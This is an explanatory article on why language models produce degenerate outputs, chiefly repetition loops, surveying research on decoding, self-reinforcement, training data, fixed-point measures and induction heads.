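# What degenerate outputs reveal about the mechanisms of language models

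## How a language model produces text and what counts as a degenerate output

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. The entries, called tokens, are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. The program writes an answer by repeating this computation and adding one token each time. The result is usually fluent and useful, but sometimes the model repeats one sentence until it reaches a length limit, or drifts into text unrelated to the request. An output is degenerate when the text has lost its function but the model keeps generating. The line between degenerate outputs and ordinary errors is not sharp, and some of the failures on long inputs are borderline cases.

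### One token through a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that passes each token through a stack of similar layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running sum to which each component adds.

Given the text "The cat sat on the", the model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers from a large learned table. Each layer then adds to that vector, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. The last "the" starts with the same embedding as any other "the", but by the upper layers its hidden state also carries information about cats and sitting.

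That information arrives through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from the hidden state $x_i$ at position $i$: a query $q_i = W_q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_k x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v x_i$, where the matrices $W$ come from training. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at all positions so far, and mixes the values accordingly:

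$$\text{output}_i = W_{proj}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction on the right is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A head's shares sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and in many models much of the total goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Other heads have more obvious functions. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely.

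The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention and works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the hidden state by its input weights, passes the result through a non-linear function to get an activation, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the hidden state. Roughly, the input weights determine which pattern activates the neuron, and the output vector determines what the neuron contributes.

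After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the last position by one more matrix, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because heads and neurons only add to the hidden state, researchers can split a logit into their contributions and estimate how much a particular head raised or lowered the logit for "mat".

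A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The process has no step for removing a token, so a bad choice becomes part of the input for every later choice. This is why a small error can grow into a long stretch of bad output.

### Choosing the token

Suppose only three continuations are possible, with logits 2 for "mat", 1 for "sofa" and 0 for "roof". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "mat". The alternative is to draw at random, with a setting called temperature, $T$, that divides the logits $z$ before the softmax:

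$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. The formula is undefined at $T = 0$, so by convention that setting means greedy decoding. Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and its maximum for three tokens is about 1.58 bits.

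| Temperature | "mat" | "sofa" | "roof" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.47 |

Researchers usually report a model's entropy at temperature 1, regardless of the decoding rule. A greedy run can therefore have high entropy even though its output is fixed, because entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities were.

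The same numbers show why greedy decoding makes loops more likely. If a loop is ten tokens long and each next token has the same odds as "mat", the model completes one full round in under 2% of cases at temperature 1, in about 24% at temperature 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding. Real loops are harder to escape than this, because the probability of the next repetition tends to rise as the loop continues. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that all the open reasoning models it tested looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose.

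Another common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, even when repeating them would be correct. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a strong penalty turned the stock phrase "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus" because the model had already used the normal wording.

### Four kinds of failure

The best-known degenerate output is the repetition loop. PC Gamer (2025) reported in August that Google's Gemini, after failing to fix a coding bug, produced the sentence "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row. Google's product lead called this an "infinite looping bug", though the wording is easy to read as despair.

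Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a text as having entered a cycle of length $n$ if, from some position on, every token equals the one $n$ places later. Nobody can observe an endless text, so in practice researchers use a threshold. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Both tests miss looser forms of repetition, such as a numbered list that keeps counting upwards while several of its entries give the same answer.

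A second failure appears when a model responds to its own text. When two copies of a chatbot talk only to each other, a conversation that began with a real subject may end in pages of mutual thanks and farewells.

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. When users asked the model to repeat the name, it output "distribute".

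Models can also break down on long inputs. For example, a user might paste in a 300-page contract and ask for the notice period, which is on page 140. The model may reply that the contract has none, or give a typical figure that appears nowhere in it. This is the hardest of the four failures to spot, because the answer reads well even though it doesn't match the document.

### Why a failure can inform, and why it can mislead

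The case for studying breakdowns is older than language models. Simon (1996) observed in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that a bridge in normal use behaves simply as a level surface for vehicles, and that we learn about its materials only when someone overloads it. When a device does its job well, its behaviour reflects the job. Many internal designs would produce the same behaviour, so we can infer little about the design from it.

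Training adjusts a transformer's components until they work on the training text, but does little to constrain how they behave on other text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that drift into unrelated text when a user asks them to repeat a single word. It traces the fault to the first attention layer, which marks the first token of a text but fails to distinguish it from a long run of identical tokens. The marking works on ordinary prose, so a researcher could study it there for a long time without suspecting that the same rule also applies to a word repeated hundreds of times.

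This argument works only if the conditions lie outside what training covered, which is doubtful for repetition. Training corpora contain a lot of repetitive text, so some loops may faithfully reproduce something the model learned. Those loops would reveal more about the corpus than about an overloaded component.

A worse problem is that one output can have several causes. Mahaut and Franzon tested this by giving Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and letting it continue greedily. It fell into repetition in 82% of cases. They then built a second set of prompts by presenting each looping passage twice, so that the model had a pattern to copy. Both sets of prompts led to the same loops, token for token.

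After natural text, the probability of the looping tokens was high from the start and entropy was low. With the copying prompts, the model's predictions were uncertain at first and became confident only around the second round. One attention head (layer 8, head 12) contributed to continuing the loop in the natural case and to breaking it in the copying case.

Part of the gap in confidence probably comes from the study's design, since the researchers selected natural prompts that led into a loop. In the smallest model they tried, the same two heads dominated in both conditions. But the warning that identical text is weak evidence of an identical mechanism still seems right.

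### What counts as evidence for a mechanism

Correlation is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. A researcher records some internal quantity and checks whether it changes along with the failure. Mahaut and Franzon's results on attention heads are correlational, because they estimated which tokens each head favoured without switching any head off. Correlation doesn't show which way the cause runs. For instance, entropy falls during a loop, which could be because low entropy keeps the loop going or because a loop is easy to predict.

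A somewhat stronger test is to predict the failure, or some property linked to it, from hidden states. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the vectors at a given layer. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the information is present at that layer, possibly before anything has gone wrong in the output. That may be enough for a warning signal, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) put probes on the bottom rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", the rung for associations.

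Information that a probe can read from a model's hidden states may contribute little to the model's output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, but removing the directions it relied on did not lower accuracy on the harder test sets. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point.

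These models had two layers with one head each. Further tests suggested that depth does help steer the attention, so calling it "unused" would be too strong. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found something similar in Google's much larger Gemma, where a probe could read a signal but altering that signal did not reliably change the model's risk-taking.

Researchers can go further by intervening on a component. In ablation, they switch off a head or a neuron by setting its output to zero or to its average, and see which behaviour changes. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces the output with the one that the same component produced on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one component's activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum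 run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Setting its output to zero might also have damaged the model's general ability to process English.

Patching activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Patching activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. When either of two heads can do a job alone, knocking out one may change nothing, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the head plays no role.

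Models often have such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of what the removed component had contributed, so the experiment showed less than a third of that component's real effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that this self-repair can lead researchers to misattribute what the component did.

Even a clean result may arise because setting an activation to zero put the model in a state that never occurs naturally. The result also covers only the prompts tested. If switching off a neuron stops a loop on 200 prompts, the neuron contributed to the loop on those prompts. To call it *the* cause of looping, researchers must also assume that no other pathway matters, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that they should state such assumptions.

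Retraining a model with one factor changed gives the strongest evidence about why a failure exists at all. The standard example is *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), by Huayang Li and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 on portions of text sorted by how repetitive they were, and found that the more repetitive the training text, the more repetitive the output. To test the cause directly, they then blocked attention to repeated words during training. Few groups can afford to train many models, so results like this cover only a small number of models and one training recipe.

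Comparing finished models takes less work than running a training experiment, but the models differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, started 17 models from 96 random pairs of tokens, always took the most probable next token given the last two, and counted how often the process got stuck on one token. The share was 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, a transformer of similar size whose developers used the same training corpus. Corpus and size therefore do not fully determine how often a model gets stuck, at least on this measure, which concerns two-token fragments and not normal generated text. Vera Zúñiga states that such a comparison cannot refute a training experiment.

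Some researchers would rank evidence from ablation (switching off parts of a trained model) above evidence from retraining. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) rated their evidence from ablating heads in small models as "strong, causal", but their evidence from retraining with an altered architecture as only "medium". They wanted to know which parts of a trained network do a certain job. Ablation tests this more directly, because changing the architecture may alter much else besides the part of interest. Retraining provides the stronger evidence when the experimenters change only one thing and the question is where the failure came from.

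## Why each repetition makes the next one more likely

Each completed copy of a phrase raises the probability of another copy, so the chance of leaving a repetition loop shrinks as the loop runs. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. If the chance of leaving stayed the same on every round, a model sampling at ordinary temperatures would soon draw a different token and the text would move on. Researchers mostly agree that self-reinforcement happens, but disagree about whether it comes from the training text or from something about the trained network.

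### Measuring the feedback

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed early on that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated in a model's input. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, long or short, including randomly sampled ones.

They also counted how often loops appeared when GPT-2 Large continued 5,000 openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of continuations ended this way, compared with 0.28% of the human-written texts. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold (here 0.95), the figure was 0.36%.

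The model assigns far higher probability to the loops produced by greedy decoding than to human writing. The greedy continuations had a perplexity of 1.50 and the human texts 12.38, where perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text and 1 means perfect prediction. This is evidence against the idea that greedy decoding simply fails to find the text that the model rates most probable. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, which makes human text less predictable than it could be. That seems a good explanation of why greedy text is dull, but it doesn't explain why the probability climbs with each copy.

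Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how the probability of a sentence's tokens rises as the sentence is repeated. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it single sentences repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For "I love oranges", for example, they would compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

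A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. Strings of random tokens showed the same effect, so the sentence didn't have to make sense. But when a sentence was more probable to begin with, its probability rose faster and levelled off higher. This makes greedy decoding prone to repetition, because it picks the most probable token at each step and so tends to produce probable sentences.

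A small rise in the ceiling on each token's probability can turn a brief stutter into a loop that random sampling rarely breaks. In a loop of ten tokens at temperature 1, if each token has a probability of 0.9, the model completes another round about 35% of the time and on average finishes less than one more round before leaving the loop. At 0.99 the average is about nine more rounds, and at 0.999 it is about a hundred.

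Imitation of whole repeated sentences can't be the source, since only 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia corpus directly repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut: when the latest words match an earlier passage, copy whatever came next there. (Induction heads do this kind of copying.)

They also showed that further training can reverse the effect. Their method, DITTO, fine-tunes a model on artificial text made of one repeated sentence, training it to give each copy about half the probability of the previous one. Afterwards, the probability fell with each copy. The share of duplicate sentences in greedy output dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%, and the model predicted ordinary text slightly better than before. Two other training methods that penalise repeated words also reduced repetition in the output, but the probabilities still rose when the researchers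 gave those models repeated sentences. A transformer therefore doesn't have to reinforce its own repetitions, but these results don't explain why ordinary training produces one that does.

### Words that many others lead to

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They start with a simplified model, a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. The inflow of word $j$ is the sum of these probabilities over all the words that could precede it:

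$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i B_{ij}$$

A word's inflow is the sum of the probabilities that other words lead to it. This sum can exceed one, unlike the probabilities of everything that can follow a single word. If "involved", "interested" and "participate" lead to "in" with probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, they alone give "in" an inflow of 2.1. Inflow also differs from frequency, because a fairly uncommon word can have high inflow if many rare words almost always lead to it. Presumably, text keeps returning to high-inflow words, and each return is another chance to repeat the same sequence.

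To make this precise, they define an average repetition probability:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, adds up each word's probability of returning to where it started after $2k$ steps, enough to go round a $k$-step loop twice. The denominator contains $\zeta n$, the average number of words that can follow a given word. When many continuations are possible, long loops contribute little to $R$. Greedy decoding allows only one continuation per word, so $\zeta n = 1$, the terms no longer shrink, and $R$ can grow without limit. Fu and colleagues prove an upper bound on $R$ that increases with inflow.

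One proposed remedy is to merge pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary entries, so the model no longer makes a separate, nearly certain prediction of "in" after "involved". At settings where the output was about as predictable as human text, repeated snippets made up 29% of the text with merging and 37% with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9.

Xu and colleagues point out a serious gap in the theory, which is that a Markov chain cannot reinforce anything. In such a chain, "oranges" is exactly as likely to follow "love" in the hundredth copy as in the first. Fu and colleagues extend their result to full language models, but they treat the influence of earlier context as small random deviations that average zero, whereas in self-reinforcement the context makes the same tokens more likely with every repetition. Inflow might help explain how a text gets back to a word it has already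 used, but not why leaving the loop becomes harder each time.

### Repetition in the training text

*Repetition In Repetition Out* presents the more influential version of the data account, and its training experiments give the strongest evidence that the data matter. It compares GPT-2 models trained on more and less repetitive text from five datasets, and finds that the models amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. The paper measures repetition with rep-2, the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one.

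For the test that blocked attention to repeated words, they trained on full datasets and hid all occurrences of a repeated sequence with probability 0.6. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. They also tried the remedies from the two earlier papers.

| Training method (Wikipedia text) | rep-2 of greedy output | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.1% | 22.0 |
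| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| DITTO | 44.2% | – |
| All high-inflow pairs merged | 41.9% | – |
| Only the repetitive high-inflow pairs merged | 43.6% | – |
| As many high-inflow pairs merged at random | 52.4% | – |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | – |

The last three training methods test the inflow account. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that repeat within a passage worked nearly as well as merging all of them, though it affected 8% of the training words instead of 31%. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs made things worse. So merging appears to help mainly because it removes repetition from the training text. The benefit is small, however. DITTO also helped much less here than in the original experiments, which used a different base model and other measures of repetition.

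*Repetition In Repetition Out* attributes self-reinforcement to learning from ordinary repetition. An article about generals will use the word "generals" many times, and a model predicts the second appearance better if it has access to the first. When the researchers hid earlier appearances of such topical words from a trained GPT-2, the probability it gave to later appearances dropped noticeably. Hiding earlier appearances of grammatical words had no such effect. A model can therefore learn that words tend to recur without ever reading a sentence repeated ten times, and in a loop it applies this rule to its own output. So the rarity of repeated sentences in human text doesn't rule out training data as the cause.

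But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the data from that of the network. Hiding repeated words left the training text unchanged but removed the model's chance to learn to copy from context, so the result fits equally well with the claim that copying components in the trained network cause loops. Perplexity also rose from 22.0 to 28.3, which suggests that the lost ability was useful. The natural interpretation is that repetitive text teaches the model to copy, and that copying then sustains the loops.

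Making models larger did not by itself stop the repetition. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but little beyond that size, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Fine-tuning made a larger difference. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters had a rep-2 of 48%, which fell to 15% after fine-tuning on instructions and answers that contained little repetition. Fine-tuning on a more repetitive dataset built from Wikipedia raised it to 54%. The two datasets surely differ in other ways, and these models are several generations old. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which studies small models that transcribe scanned documents, still describes self-reinforcing loops and concludes that degeneration has no single root cause.

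"Repetition in the training data" can also mean that the same documents appear many times in the corpus. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small set of repeated documents. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced an 800-million-parameter model to roughly the performance of a model half its size. A few repeats did little harm, as did repeating a tiny set a very large number of times. The damage peaked in between. They suspect that in this range the model can just about memorise the repeated documents and uses much of its capacity to do so.

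Duplicate documents in the training data harmed copying most. When repeated documents made up 3% of training, the worst-affected models predicted ordinary text only as well as models 1.15 times smaller, and copied text only as well as models three times smaller. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying with consecutive copies of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most models predicted each further copy better than the last, which is self-reinforcement, but in the worst-affected models extra copies made no difference. It seems that repetition within documents teaches a model to reinforce repetitions, while duplicating whole documents can destroy that tendency. This is an inference, since the experiment measured how well models predicted copied text, not how often they looped.

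### Where a fragment of text leads

The census of 17 models by Vera Zúñiga, in which Pythia-160M got stuck far more often than the similar GPT-Neo-125M, suggests that the training text doesn't determine everything. A small example makes its measure easier to follow. Suppose a language has eight tokens and greedy decoding uses only the current token to choose the next:

| Current token | Next token |
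|---|---|
| "at" | "the" |
| "of" | "the" |
| "the" | "end" |
| "end" | "of" |
| "day" | "." |
| "night" | "." |
| "." | newline |
| newline | newline |

Text that starts with "at" continues as "at the end of the end of the end of", repeating a cycle of three tokens forever. Text that starts with "day" reaches a full stop and then repeats newlines forever, because the newline is a fixed point, a token whose successor is itself. Four of the eight possible starts end at the newline, so the fixed-point fraction is 0.5.

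If we change one entry so that a newline leads to a full stop, the same four starts still reach the newline, but the text then alternates between newlines and full stops. The fixed-point fraction falls to zero because none of the starts stays at the newline.

Every path in a table like this must end in a fixed point or a cycle, because there are only eight tokens and each always has the same successor. The same is true of greedy decoding with any fixed window, however good the model. A normal transformer need not loop within its context length, because its input grows with every token and never exactly recurs. A loop persists only if the model keeps choosing the same tokens as the input grows, and self-reinforcement makes that likely.

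The measure for real models works on pairs of tokens:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \, p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) found that 18 of 24 random starts in Pythia-410M ended at the newline, while starts in GPT-2 Medium ended at 11 different endpoints. In eight of the 17 models in the later census, at least 30% of starts reached a fixed point and at least 30% ended at the same token. Vera Zúñiga calls these eight models funnels. They came from seven model families and five training corpora. All 17 models stayed in the same classes when tested with a second set of random starts.

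The most informative comparison covers models trained on the same corpus, the Pile, including RWKV and Mamba. Unlike transformers, these two carry forward a summary of earlier text instead of attending to it.

| Model | Fixed-point fraction | Most common endpoint | Share of starts ending there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.432 | newline | 0.432 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.052 | "side" | 0.464 |
| RWKV-169M | 0.000 | newline | 0.474 |
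| Mamba-130M | 0.000 | "The" | 0.573 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 0.036 | newline | 0.594 |

All four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, were funnels, and none of the three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion, was. Both families are transformers and their sizes overlap, so neither size nor whether a model is a transformer explains the split.

The two columns show separately where paths go and whether they stay there. Similar shares of paths reach the newline in Pythia-160M and RWKV-169M, but a newline leads to another newline only in Pythia. Vera Zúñiga proposes that the fixed-point fraction is roughly the share of paths that reach the endpoint, multiplied by 1 if the endpoint leads to itself and by 0 if it doesn't. Under this proposal, the corpus determines how many paths reach the endpoint, and something about the trained network determines whether the endpoint repeats.

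The claim about the corpus has weak support. All five models were trained on the Pile, yet they favour three different endpoints. The models agree strongly on the newline only within the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, where six of seven share it. "Something about the trained network" is also a loose category, because the models differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and data order.

The census gives little support to the inflow account. In 12 of 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common endpoint ranked in the top tenth of tokens by inflow, but common tokens tend to have high inflow. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the endpoint had unusually high inflow in only one model. Paths seem to end at common tokens whether or not their inflow is unusual.

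The measure is observational, and its scope is also narrow. The census gave the models no prompt, and a prompt can change the fraction greatly. In Vera Zúñiga's *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents raised the fraction from 0.214 to 0.979 in Falcon3-1B and lowered it from 0.510 to zero in Qwen1.5-1.8B. Such effects persisted when the starting pairs of tokens came from real text instead of being random. Widening the window from two tokens to 16 reduced the fraction to zero in four of six models.

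A two-token window also has no room for earlier copies of a phrase, so self-reinforcement cannot occur in it. The census shows where a fragment leads, but nobody has yet established whether models with high fractions loop more in normal use. Vera Zúñiga gives a reason for caution about such measures. In a related experiment, a sharp transition measured to three decimal places came from the experimental set-up, not from any language model.

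### Degeneration as collapse onto an attractor

The fixed point and the cycle in the eight-token example are both attractors, patterns that a process moves towards and then stays in. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) applies the same idea to models that use their full context. It represents each position in a text by a vector $x_t$ of the log-probabilities of every possible next token. These vectors trace a path as the text proceeds, and degeneration would show up as a path confined to a smaller region.

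Their measure counts how often the path comes close to a point it has visited before. Let $S(\varepsilon)$ be the fraction of all pairs of vectors that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. The correlation dimension is the exponent $d$ in

$$S(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^d \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0$$

For points spread along a line, doubling a small $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of close pairs, so $d = 1$. For points spread over a surface, it quadruples the number, so $d = 2$. A path that kept returning to exactly the same few points would have dimension zero.

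Articles from a philosophy encyclopedia had an average dimension of 6.27, and explicitly repetitive texts averaged 1.83. In a second test, GPT-4o wrote normal and deliberately bad answers to 20 questions, and Falcon3-10B computed the probabilities. The normal answers averaged 5.04, bland ones 4.51, incoherent ones 3.96 and repetitive ones 3.80. Perplexity was less consistent, since it fell for repetitive answers but rose for incoherent ones.

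Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe degeneration as a sudden and generally irreversible collapse. They compare it to a "boundary crisis", in which a chaotic system abruptly loses its usual range of motion and settles elsewhere. The averages above show that bad text has a lower dimension, but they don't test whether degeneration is such a collapse, because GPT-4o wrote the bad answers on request and Falcon3-10B had not collapsed.

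In a more direct experiment, eight models generated the text themselves by continuing a list of random names. The dimension of their output ranged from 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 8.89 for Yi1.5-34B, and the ranking closely matched the models' scores on a benchmark of long-text completion (rank correlation 0.952). Still, the attractor picture describes loops more than it explains them. It fits self-reinforcement well, since each copy would bring the model closer to a state where the next copy is nearly certain, but it is compatible with either account of where the self-reinforcement comes from.

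Computing the dimension requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every step, which commercial services usually don't provide. It also requires comparing every pair of steps, which takes about 50 million comparisons for a text of 10,000 tokens. Du and Tanaka-Ishii made the calculation more than ten times faster by reducing the vocabulary and optimising the code, and it needs no more memory than normal generation.

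## Induction heads and the neurons that copy earlier text

Xu and colleagues suspected that a copying shortcut causes self-reinforcement, and researchers have found such a mechanism, centered on the induction head, inside trained transformers. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it in very small models in 2021. Olsson and colleagues then showed that it also appears in larger models, abruptly and early in training. This explanation is easier to test than those based on language or training data, because experimenters can switch off heads and neurons and see whether the loops stop.

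### How the circuit copies a token

If a text begins "Ada Quill met Ada", a good model should predict "Quill" next, even if the name "Ada Quill" never appeared in its training data. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce this prediction.

One is a previous-token head in an early layer, which attends from each position to the position before it. At "Quill", it adds information about "Ada" to the hidden state, which then represents both the token "Quill" and the fact that "Ada" came before it.

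The induction head is in a later layer. At the second "Ada", its query matches the keys of positions that record "Ada" as the preceding token. Only the position of "Quill" does, so the head attends mostly to that position. The value vector from there carries the token's identity, and the head's output raises the logit for "Quill". If "Quill" had a probability of 1% before, adding 4 to its logit raises the probability to about 36%.

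To find such heads, researchers give the model a string of $s$ random tokens followed by the same string again, so that only copying can predict the second half. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a common measure, the prefix-matching score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

Here $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of attention from the $i$-th token of the second copy to the token after the matching token in the first copy. A score near 1 means that the head puts almost all of its attention on the token that should come next. Some high-scoring heads nevertheless make that token less likely.

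Ordinary text repeats itself often enough for a model to benefit from copying. Of the 41.7 billion tokens that Şahin and colleagues used for training, 31.7% completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context window. *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* reports that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. This finding fits the account that models learn to copy from ordinary repetition in their training data.

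### From copying to looping

The circuit works the same way on text that the model has just written. Suppose the model produces a ten-token phrase twice. Every token of the second copy has a match in the first, so at each step the induction head promotes the token that continues the phrase. After the third copy, the head has three earlier places to copy from.

A toy calculation shows how this could produce the curve that Xu and colleagues measured, in which the probability rises with each copy and then levels off. Imagine a context of 40 unrelated tokens followed by $n$ copies of the phrase. Let the induction head give a score of 2 to the one matching position in each copy and a score of 0 to everything else. After the softmax, the matching positions together receive this share of the head's attention:

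$$\frac{n e^2}{n e^2 + 9n + 40}$$

The share is 13% with one copy, 30% with five and 40% with twenty, and it can never exceed 45%. Real heads often match far more sharply than this, in which case a single copy is nearly enough and further copies add little. But the calculation shows that a loop can get stronger without any component changing, because the same head contributes more when there are more copies to match.

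People handle repeated text differently from language models. Researchers asked volunteers to predict the next word in passages that contained repeated spans. GPT-2's predictions resembled the volunteers' on the first reading but soon diverged on the repeats. The researchers traced the divergence to particular attention heads in a middle layer. When they gave those heads a bias towards recent text, a crude form of forgetting, the model's predictions became much more like the volunteers'.

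So the circuit could sustain a loop. Intervening on it would show whether it does so in practice and how much of the looping it accounts for.

### Induction heads that dominate the output

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the claim in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five instruction-tuned models, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, to repeat a token a given number of times, from 2 to 512. As the requested number grew, the models overshot it by more, and eventually they kept repeating the token until they hit the length limit. This happened more easily with common tokens than with rare ones, which the models often stopped repeating too soon.

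They picked out induction heads by activation patching, using a random sequence in which the right continuation was a copy of an earlier token. The corrupted version had a random token in place of the one to be copied. Each head's score is the share of the correct token's lost logit that patching restores:

$$I = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

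A head with $I = 0.3$ restores 30% of the lost logit by itself. Wang and colleagues counted the top 2% of heads as induction heads and defined a "toxicity ratio", $\tau$, as the share of the total influence that belongs to them:

$$\tau_t = \frac{\sum_{\text{induction heads}} |I_t|}{\sum_{\text{all heads}} |I_t|}$$

They call the state toxic when the ratio $\tau$ reaches 0.65. In Qwen2.5-7B, $\tau$ rose steeply while the model repeated a token and stayed fairly low while it answered questions from two standard benchmarks. Entropy also fell faster in the toxic state.

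Wang and colleagues chose induction heads for their influence on copying, so the definition nearly guarantees that these heads have a large share of the influence during repetition. It is also unclear how to compute $I$ for an exam question, where there is no token to copy. Their proof that toxicity makes entropy collapse assumes that, one step earlier, the model spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. For Qwen, that would mean an entropy of about 12 nats (17 bits), but their measured entropy starts at 4.8.

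The mitigation is better evidence because it changes the heads. At generation step $t$, Wang and colleagues divide each induction head's output by $\log(t + 2)$. With natural logarithms, this leaves about 40% of the output at step 10 and 16% at step 512. If the heads' influence shrinks in proportion to their output, a toxicity ratio of 0.65 would fall to about 0.23 by step 512.

The change did stop the runaway repetition in Qwen2.5-7B, and the perplexity of ordinary generated text rose only from 2.21 to 2.25. The paper describes the repaired model as following requested counts accurately up to 512. Its own comparison of scaling rules doesn't bear this out:

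| Change to the induction heads | Tokens produced when asked for 512 |
|---|---|
| Divide by $\log(t+2)$ | 118.9 |
| Divide by $t$ | 186.7 |
| Halve throughout | Ran to the length limit |

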